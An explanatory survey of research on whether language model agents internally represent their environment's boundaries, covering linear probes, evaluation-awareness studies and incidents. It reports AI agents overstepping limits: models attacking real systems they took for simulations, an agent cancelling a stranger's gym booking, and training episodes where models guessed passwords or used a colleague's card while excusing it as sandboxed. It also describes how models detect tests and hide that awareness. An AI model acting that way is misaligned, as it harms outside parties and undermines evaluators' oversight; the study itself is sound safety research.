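# Do language model agents internally represent the boundaries of their environment?

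## What an environment boundary is, and what it means to represent one

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell that runs commands, a browser, or a programming interface to an outside service. Agents write software, analyse data, make bookings and search computer networks for weaknesses. An environment boundary is any line between what an agent's task covers and what lies outside it. For example, a boundary can separate the task's files from somebody else's, practice copies of machines from machines that serve customers, or tests that a developer stages before release from real use.

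Researchers want to know whether agents encode these boundaries internally, in the numbers a model computes while it works, and whether the encoding affects what the agent does. The question became more practical in July 2026, when the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached real outside systems during security tests whose prompts described a simulation with no internet access. The models treated those systems as part of the exercise. A transcript of such a test shows what a model wrote and did, but it does not establish whether the model internally represented the difference between simulated and real systems.

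### The agent loop and the sandbox

An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. If the prompt grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction.

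Everything the model receives about its surroundings during a run therefore comes through that growing prompt. Some of it is description. Codex inserts one message with the folders the agent may write to, its network access and the rules for when it must ask the user for permission, and another with the current working directory. The rest is tool output.

The limits are set outside the model. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. A production system is a live system that real people or organisations depend on. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do: the sandbox enforces limits on the agent's actions, while a layer of rules, which users, projects and organisations can each set, records which actions are allowed. The prompt's description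 may not match either one. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox message covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions. An agent can therefore have a correct description of its sandbox and still have a tool that the sandbox does not restrict.

### Test, simulation and permission

When people say that an agent "knows where it is", they may mean any of three things. They may mean that it can tell a test from real use, which is whether somebody set up the run to observe it. They may mean that it can tell simulated effects from real ones, which is whether an action will change anything that people outside the environment depend on. Or they may mean that it can tell permitted resources from forbidden ones, which is whether a file, account or machine falls within its scope, meaning the systems and resources that the people in charge have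 authorised it to act on.

In a typical laboratory test all three answers line up, which is probably why people run them together. They come apart easily.

| Situation | Test or real use | Effects | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercise in a sealed sandbox | Test | Simulated | Permitted |
| Decoy customer database in that sandbox, marked off limits | Test | Simulated | Forbidden |
| Security exercise with an accidental live internet connection | Test | Real | Forbidden for outsiders' systems |
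| Trial of new code on a company's staging server | Real use | None for customers | Permitted |
| Update to a live web shop at the owner's request | Real use | Real | Permitted |
| Cancellation of a stranger's gym booking to free a place | Real use | Real | Forbidden |

A staging server is a copy of a live system on which engineers try out changes before customers see them. Work there is ordinary work for a real employer, but a mistake harms no customer. The accidental connection occurred in the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July. A test can also have real effects by design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

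The gym booking comes from an August 2026 case that Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) recount in *Trilemma*. A user asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent used an unsecured interface to cancel another member's reservation, which the user had never requested and the agent could not undo. The case involved no test or simulation that could have confused the agent. It was able to cancel the reservation but did not have permission to.

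An agent's reasoning can also be right about whether a target is real but wrong about whether it is in scope. Anthropic found that in one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was a real company, then assumed that the company was in scope. An agent that makes this mistake needs to check whose system it is attacking, since it has already identified the target as real.

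Suppose a researcher records a model's internal activity during a hundred sandboxed tests and a hundred ordinary conversations, and finds a signal that separates them. The tests have a different purpose and their effects are simulated, so the signal might track either difference, or something more superficial, such as the tidy formatting of test prompts. The researcher can tell these apart only with data in which they vary independently. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes a step in this direction. Its researchers summarised tasks from the institute's own everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran them inside testing software. The task stays realistic while the environment becomes a test, which separates suspicion about the task from suspicion about the environment. Suspicion about the task may be unavoidable, since many dangerous situations that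 testers care about hardly occur in present-day deployment.

### Activations, chain of thought and AUROC

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each of its layers. The activations of later tokens depend on those of earlier ones, and the activation at the last layer determines what the model writes next. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers use tools to interpret them. The most common is a linear probe, which is a direction in the space of activations, learned from labelled examples. Researchers use it to score any new activation for a concept such as "this is a test".

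Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It is output, like any other text the model produces, though it is easy to mistake for a view of the model's internal processing. It does not always include everything that affects what the model does.

Researchers usually measure how well a probe separates two groups by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three test runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real-use runs score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a test run with a real-use run, and the test run scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using the probe as an alarm requires choosing a cut-off score above which a run counts as a test, but AUROC is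 calculated without one, so an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that the probe is right 83% of the time.

The example is close to a real result. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, for the difference between testing and deployment. Their best probe scored 0.829, compared with 0.517 for a random direction.

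### Four claims of rising strength

In machine learning, people often call any activation a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more, drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to get the property wrong. Applied to an agent and its boundaries, and with time added, this gives four claims that need separate evidence:

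- Decodability: a classifier can recover the distinction from the agent's activations.
- Updating: the encoded value changes during a run as new evidence arrives.
- Accuracy: the encoded value matches the actual boundary, even where the prompt describes it wrongly.
- Influence: what the agent does depends on the encoded value.

Decodability is the easiest to establish, but a high score can mislead because a flexible enough classifier can fit almost any labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends training the same kind of probe on random labels as a control task and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scored 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, the high score would mostly reflect the probe's ability to memorise.

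A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the concept. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but were detecting something else. The original data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from above 80% to between 40% and 60%.

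A single measurement can't show whether a representation updates. Each token has its own activations, so a distinction that is clear at the start of a run may have faded ten thousand tokens later, or may still have its old value despite new evidence. The natural test is to track the score through a long run, introduce a piece of evidence at a known point, and see whether the score changes and stays changed. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how consistent over time a belief-like representation should be, partly because nobody in 2024 had sophisticated ways to measure this. But such consistency is hard to treat as optional for an agent that works for hours.

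Testing whether a representation is accurate requires cases where appearances and facts differ. In a misconfigured test, a model might encode "simulated" because the prompt says so, even though the environment is real. A probe could read that encoding perfectly, but the encoding would still be wrong. It also matters which surface features vary. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had open models distinguish test material from real use. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, reached an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Its score fell to 0.508, close to chance, on a set that also contained real requests laid out like benchmark questions and tests in casual wording, because it had been sorting by format.

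Most safety arguments depend on the claim that a representation has a causal effect, which a probe cannot establish. For example, a network could copy one of its inputs into an internal unit whose outgoing connections all have a weight of zero. A probe could read the input from that unit perfectly, even though the unit would have no effect on the rest of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the point formally, with a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a gap between information and use, which researchers can partly close by intervening.

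One intervention deletes the information. If h is an activation and w the direction of the probe, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / w·w) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w and keeps everything else. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the model then behaves differently, the deleted part probably mattered. Another intervention transplants that part from a run with the property into a run without it, and checks whether behaviour follows. Editing the prompt is a different experiment: it shows whether evidence changes the agent's actions, but not which activations carry the effect.

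*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains that these interventions can leave recoverable information behind or damage other properties that correlate with the target. A null result is also weak evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of information that can be decoded from a model's activations without visibly influencing its behaviour. They instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, then shifted its activations along their probe directions. This restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas a line about deployment at the end of the prompt restored 83%. The probe's AUROC did not indicate that the shift would have so little effect. The result does not rule out that the model uses the distinction the probes decode, since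 the underperformance came from an explicit instruction and the test covered only one behaviour.

The four claims do not build strictly on one another. An agent could mistakenly represent a live environment as simulated and act on that representation, which would be influence without accuracy, and arguably the most dangerous combination. Not every purpose requires all four claims to hold. An alarm can work on a signal that the agent ignores, as long as the signal is accurate. Assurance that the agent will hold back on live systems also requires the signal to influence the agent's behavior.

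### Why "the model believes" needs care

In its July report, Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on what the models wrote in their chain of thought. After a longer investigation, it partly withdrew the claim, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

Evidence of what a model believes can come from at least four sources: what it writes during a task, how it answers questions, what it does, and its activations. These sources can disagree. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When investigators interrupted the transcript to ask about real-world harm, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when they described the answer as a private note. Adding signs that the internet was real changed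 what the model wrote far more than what it did. Readings of its activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Nayan and colleagues found a similar disagreement between activations and behaviour in open models, where probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 under rewordings that pushed the models' behaviour below chance.

Anthropic's investigators put most trust in chain of thought and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. They put less trust in activation tools, whose results leave more room for interpretation. Herrmann and Levinstein would not treat an activation alone as the model's true belief either. For them, a belief-like representation has to be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model, each to some degree. When they wrote, they looked inside the model largely because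 its behaviour offered so little evidence. Agents now produce far more behaviour to study. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 transcript alone contains nearly 1,900 actions against which to check any reading of the model's internal state.

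## How agents infer where they are and keep track of it

An agent has to infer where it is from its prompt and what its tools return. It then has to update that inference during a run that may last hours. Researchers have studied the first step far more than the second.

### Cues in the prompt and the environment

The plainest cue is a direct statement that the model is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) placed short notes before the same requests, for four models and six languages. Compared with no note, a note openly describing the conversation as a scored safety evaluation raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points. A hint in metadata raised it by 9 points. A notice about logging raised it by 7.1 points if it mentioned evaluation, but by only 2.5 if it gave service quality as the reason, so the models reacted mostly to the mention of evaluation,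 not the logging.

Few tests are this explicit. More often the task looks odd. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) describe an early case in which Claude 3 Opus, while retrieving a fact from a text, speculated that somebody had inserted the fact "to test if I was paying attention". Careless details also reveal tests. A realism rubric for test scenarios in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) deducts points for phone numbers like (555) 555-5555, a chief executive called John Smith, and tool output in a format that no real system would produce.

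Time is a cue that test designers easily overlook. In Taraz and colleagues' simulations, some agents treated the environment as simulated without doubting the people or data in it, mostly because they noticed that the clock moved forward with each tool call. In one of the 2026 security tests that reached the live internet, a model mistook a reply that arrived in 0.155 seconds for a sign that the internet was fake, because it expected a real connection to be slower. It later took a genuine certificate (a file with which a website proves its identity) as a sign that the internet was real.

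Dates can systematically mislead a model because its training data ends months before people start using it. The true date can then look wrong to the model. Anthropic quotes a model that saw certificates from 2026 and reasoned that on the real internet they would be dated 2025.

Designers can avoid some of these cues. Anthropic's examples include implausible users, inconsistent tool responses and obviously planted bait. Designers often can't remove unusual authority or access to sensitive information, because many tests exist to find out what a model does with them. Light editing may not remove even the avoidable cues. In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, changes to the scenarios made only a modest difference to how easily Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised them as tests.

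### A sandboxed agent that identified its operator

*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, describes a test of an open-source agent called OpenClaw. The institute's researchers placed the agent in one of their own sandboxes, blocked external network access except to its language model, and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it. The agent found the institute's name in network settings and certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username, and the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand model names, from which it reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of the institute's research.

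After each round the researchers tried to remove the clues, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means. It also concluded that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation, based on both the leak and what it already knew about the institute's work. An ordinary company name in the same files would have supported a different conclusion.

Stripping the sandbox bare would still leave a cue, as AISI points out, because real machines tend to be full of old files, half-finished projects and other people's settings. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a great deal about who built its sandbox without getting out of it. It does not show that agents investigate their surroundings like this unprompted, because the researchers told this one to.

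### Classifying transcripts as test or real use

Researchers can also give a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models do this, testing nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 746 newer transcripts and twelve models. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output served a real user or an evaluator, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These figures are not directly comparable with Needham's because both the transcripts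 and the questions changed.

Part of such a score may reflect which model wrote the transcript rather than whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real-use transcripts that all six had produced. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Authorship explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Having another model rewrite the last few messages did not remove the effect. If a researcher's real-use examples come mostly from Claude and the tests come from other models, a judge can do well by recognising Claude's style.

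The wording of the question also affects the answer. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motivation was to measure a model. When asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it attributed them to a test more than 89% of the time. Both answers are reasonable, since somebody had put realistic work into a test. Averaging over the questions hides this difference.

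The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly and colleagues (April 2026), shows that models can struggle to distinguish a carefully built test from real use. The researchers inspected the requests that Claude Code sends and rebuilt its tools, request patterns and handling of long contexts. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one of an everyday coding task rerun in this scaffold and one from real use. Most models did worse than chance at identifying the test transcript. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Differences in style between model families could not have helped much, because both transcripts in each pair came from Claude models.

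With the same scaffold, all the models tested still recognised the task as more test-like than real use when it offered a chance to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Rebuilding the environment had removed most of its clues, but the task itself remained a clue.

The models in that comparison date from 2025, and later ones are better at this. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The newer model disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Test builders have improved as well. In work from Anthropic's fellows programme, giving an automated test builder real system prompts, tools and code raised its transcripts' win rate in realism comparisons from 4.6% to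 32.8%, still well short of the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the compared transcripts apart.

In all these experiments, researchers ask the model directly. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit because a model that cannot tell when asked is unlikely to work it out in the middle of a task. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

### Following a state that the transcript never mentions

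While it works, an agent needs something closer to a running record than to a single judgement of a finished transcript. For example, a login at step 40 should still count at step 400 unless something has cancelled it.

Researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for such a record. They wrote about 4,000 artificial agent sessions around a simple login system. Users could read at any time but write only after logging in. Three failed login attempts locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the count. At any moment the session was in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or in breach of a rule. The transcript never named the state. The third failure produced the same error message as the first two, so the only way to detect the lock was to count failures.

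When the model read these sessions, a linear probe on its activations recovered the correct state 88.6% of the time. A classifier using only the words of the transcript reached 76.9%, and always guessing the most common state would have scored 20%. A more telling comparison used cases where the order of the same events changes the final state, as with a login and a logout. No method that ignores order could have exceeded 60.4% on these cases, but the probe reached 80.8%, so the activations reflected the order of events as well as which events had occurred.

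The probe could not reliably distinguish "two failures" from "locked" when the only difference was whether there had been two or three failed attempts. Its accuracy was 50.8%, about chance, and no other layer did meaningfully better. In a second set of sessions that stated the lockout rule at the start, accuracy was 56%. Accuracy also fell after irrelevant turns. The probe identified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time immediately after a failed attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight irrelevant turns, when it mostly classified the state as "locked".

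A further check suggests that the model had no definite count, rather than a mistaken belief that the account was locked. The researchers trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases that the original probe had got wrong. If the model had held a definite but mistaken count, both probes should have tended to find the same mistake, but they agreed only 34% of the time. The original probe had been confident in these errors, but they were probably guesses. Anyone who uses a probe to claim that an agent "wrongly believes" it is in a sandbox should run the same check.

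*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, represents its environment as it moves through mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. A small neural network trained to read the model's activations labelled about 70% of squares correctly as wall, goal, agent and so on, compared with about 39% for a linear probe. It usually placed the agent and the goal at or near their true positions but was less precise about the walls. This coarse map also helped to explain the agent's errors, since 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been optimal on the decoded map. Some of that overlap must be chance, because the agent has only a few moves to choose from.

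The activations also carried information about upcoming moves, and reasoning changed what they contained. Before the model reasoned about a move, the network that decoded the map identified 75% of the squares correctly, and a separate network trained to predict moves got the next one right 40% of the time. After the reasoning, map accuracy had fallen to 60% and next-move accuracy had risen to 54%. An agent may therefore encode a distinction less clearly when it acts than when it surveys its surroundings, and a researcher who measures at only one of those moments could miss it.

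Real agents also have to connect the results of different tools. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) found that a linear probe could recover which earlier call had supplied an input to a later one. Transplanting activations from another run at the earlier call shifted the probe's output towards that run's dependency structure. This is evidence about how the encoding arises, but it does not show that the agent uses the encoding to choose its actions.

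These studies show that a model's activations can hold facts about a situation that the text only implies. They are weaker evidence that a model represents the boundary of its environment. The login state followed with certainty from a short list of rules, and the maze was fully visible in the prompt so that memory and belief updating would not complicate the results. No rule in the prompt determines whether a network connection is live, and the evidence may conflict. The Qwen model also only read its sessions and never acted in them. Its failure to count is no reason to expect a frontier model to fail, since a frontier model may have hundreds of times as many parameters and can write the count down.

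### Why an agent might lean towards "simulated"

An agent with ambiguous evidence about where it is can only estimate probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested whether language models track such probabilities, using sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. These are processes that move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities together are called a belief state. Linear probes could decode the belief state from the activations of ordinary language models. Where the belief state contained more information than the models needed to predict the next symbol, the probes could decode that extra information too. The processes were abstract, but deciding between "real" and "simulated" as clues come in is a problem of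 the same form.

For two possibilities, the calculation is short:

odds of real after a clue = odds of real before × (chance of the clue if real ÷ chance of the clue if simulated)

Suppose an agent starts from odds of 1 to 999 that its environment is real, then finds a certificate that is 100 times more likely to appear in a real environment than in a simulated one. The odds become 100 to 999, or about 9%, so the agent should still conclude that it is probably in a simulation. A second, independent clue of equal strength would raise the probability that the environment is real to about 91%. A strong starting assumption can therefore delay the right answer, but enough good evidence should overcome it. However, the clues may not be independent. A simulation good enough to copy certificates would probably copy dates and domain names too, so an agent that suspects an elaborate replica can discount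 every new clue.

Training could supply such a starting assumption. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Many of the training environments are simulations or have no contact with the outside world. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. The company has not tested this hypothesis directly.

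It did look for related behaviour in training, and found that in about one in 4,000 of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These cases were concentrated in tasks where the model operated a website or a computer desktop, and often a flaw in the task made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords, reset other accounts and invented data. In one case it noted that paying with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then went ahead, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

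Within certain tasks of this kind, the rates were as follows:

| Model and stage of training | Risky acts excused as simulated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, late | 0.089% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, late | 0.081% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, late | 0.074% |
| Claude Mythos 5, early | 0.65% |
| Claude Mythos 5, late | 0.14% |
| Claude Opus 5, late | 0.21% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, late | 0.022% |

The models were right that the websites and applications in these tasks were mock-ups. Anthropic worries that a model might also conclude that its behaviour is acceptable because the environment is simulated. The safety of such a model would depend on how reliably it can tell a simulation from a real environment.

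The rate for Mythos 5 fell by more than three quarters during training, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded using the simulation as an excuse. The drop is weaker evidence about whether the model assumed it was in a simulation, because these figures count only episodes in which a model both misbehaved and gave the simulation as its reason. A model that assumed every environment was a simulation would score zero if it behaved well, or if it misbehaved because of that assumption but didn't write it down.

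## Probing activations for the difference between testing and deployment

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it might be. Probes avoid this problem because they read the model's activations while it processes an ordinary prompt. Researchers outside the AI companies can do this only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all of their probes cover only the boundary between testing and deployment, and score single prompts rather than long agent runs.

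### Building a linear probe

The usual method starts with pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use. The researcher runs each prompt through the model and records the activation at a chosen token, at every layer. The probe for a layer is the direction from the average deployment activation to the average test activation:

v = (mean of test activations − mean of deployment activations) / length of this difference

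Dividing by the length makes v one unit long. The researcher scores a new activation by projecting it onto v, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two test prompts give (5, 6) and (7, 4), and two deployment prompts give (2, 2) and (4, 0). The means are (6, 5) and (3, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Six new prompts then score as follows:

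| New prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Test | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| Test | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| Deployment | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Deployment | (5, 0) | 3.0 |
| Deployment | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Deployment | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

One test prompt outscores all four deployment prompts and the other outscores three. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.875.

A common choice is the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of tests caught plus the share of deployment prompts correctly passed, minus 1. Here any threshold between 3.0 and 4.4 maximises J. It catches both tests and passes three of the four deployment prompts, so J = 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75.

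Some researchers instead fit a logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates the training examples. This direction often separates them better than the difference of means, but the probe can also more easily fit accidental patterns in the training data.

### 480 probes on one model

The 2025 study of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by Nguyen and colleagues set the pattern for most later work. They built 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers. The dataset they came to rely on contains questions such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. They appended each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the letter. They balanced the letters A and B so that the probe could not simply learn to tell them apart.

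For each training dataset, the researchers kept the probe from the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a set of 400 prompts labelled as typical of testing or of deployment. The six selected probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The best four came from layers 23 and 24, less than a third of the way through the model. The highest-scoring probe had an advantage because its training data also came from SAD. The yes-or-no probe scored 0.816 and generalized best to other benchmarks and to collections of real user requests, so they used it from then on.

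They compared the probe with two crude classifiers, one using only prompt length (AUROC 0.584) and the other a count of special characters (0.598). The probe therefore picked up more than either, though a prompt can resemble a benchmark in many ways that these two measures don't capture.

Next they applied the probe to four sets of prompts that safety researchers use to test models for deception. It classified these shares as test-like:

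| Deception test | Classified as test-like |
|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 94.2% |
| Roleplaying | 80.6% |
| AI Liar | 37.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that current safety tests may already look artificial to models. They suggested that AI Liar scored lower because its entries are concise and describe fairly realistic situations. But the probe was responding to something besides whether a prompt was a test, which complicates their conclusion. In two of the sets, scripted conversations in which the assistant deceived somebody tended to score as more test-like than honest ones, although both kinds came from tests. The prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it misclassified real users' requests when they resembled benchmark maths questions.

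### Does the signal grow with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the signal grows with model size according to a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplies it by the same factor. If the trend holds, developers could use it to forecast how badly the problem would affect future models.

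The evidence for a law is weak. The paper's graph has a smoothed trend line, but the paper reports no exponent. It counts 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family. The main analysis leaves out Qwen, the family that did not show the expected increase, because its probe results looked anomalous. The paper attributes this to possible contamination of Qwen's training data with benchmark questions. The graph plots each AUROC's distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards at 0.3 counts as much as one that ranks them correctly at 0.7. Changing one 20-billion-parameter model's conversation template also substantially changed its peak score.

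In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more model sizes within each family. Relative depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked whether a SAD prompt came from evaluation or deployment.

| Model | Peak probe AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
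|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
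| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, the scores both rise and fall in Qwen 2.5 but only fall in Gemma 2. One of the smallest models has the highest score. Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised SAD. Given the first 60% of a question, the Qwen models reproduced the rest no more accurately than the other families did, and SAD text was less predictable for all the models than similar text from elsewhere in the dataset. These checks don't rule out a vaguer familiarity with writing about AI tests, but they remove the main reason for leaving Qwen out.

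Nayan and colleagues probed 35 open models in June 2026, also using SAD. Their best result came from the same small model, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 at layer 6. This was higher than the yes-or-no probe had reached on a Llama model 70 times as large. The median relative depth of the best layer was 0.46. Across the models, the strength of the probe signal did not correlate significantly with how well a model could identify test transcripts when asked.

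So the power law does not hold for probe signals in general. Some evidence suggests that larger models do slightly better when asked. Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to AUROC, while instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. The ranking of models also depends on which texts are used. Gemma 2 27B was close to chance on Manek's SAD prompts, but its instruction-tuned version was one of the two best models at judging the chat transcripts that Nayan and colleagues used. It is unclear whether these results extend to frontier models, which are larger and mostly closed to outside researchers.

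Manek also found that the best layer for probing in Qwen 2.5 was near the end of the smaller models but at the very beginning of the two largest. Gemma 2 showed a weaker shift in the same direction. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the context earlier and more abstractly, but warns that probes cannot confirm this.

The AUROC of 0.754 may instead reflect which words the SAD prompts contain. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.02 is the first layer. As Manek describes the procedure, the probe there reads the input to that layer, before the model has combined any words with each other. The activation at an answer letter then depends only on the letter, so the "test" direction can be little more than a leftover difference between A and B. An AUROC from such a direction would be very weak evidence of what the model had inferred from the prompts.

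### Base models and later training

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at training instead of size. They built their direction from the last-token activations of 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in phrases such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". They tested it on real user requests from the WildChat collection and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six of their models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer.

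Two of the six were Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes checkpoints saved during training. The base models, which have only learned to predict text, already separated the two kinds of prompt. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then levelled off. The direction also changed little after fine-tuning. Directions from the later stages had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with one another, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

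The distinction therefore does not need to come from safety training or reinforcement learning. Base models are trained on a great deal of exam material and conversation, and telling the two apart helps to predict the next word. The near-perfect similarity between later stages is harder to interpret, because if later training barely changes the model's activations on these 16 pairs, any direction computed from them would stay nearly the same, whatever concept it represented. Comparing this direction with one for an unrelated concept would show whether it is unusually stable.

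What models write about tests keeps changing during training. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) found that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32B model mentioned being evaluated. An activation direction that had settled much earlier would not have predicted this increase.

### What else a probe might be reading

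In the two-number example, suppose the first number reflects how much a prompt looks like an exam question, and the second reflects whether it really comes from a test. The training prompts differed in both, so v gives weight to both. A real user who pastes in a multiple-choice question might produce (8, 1), which scores 5.6 and counts as a test. If all the training prompts had shared the same layout, v would have been (0, 1) and this prompt would have scored only 1.

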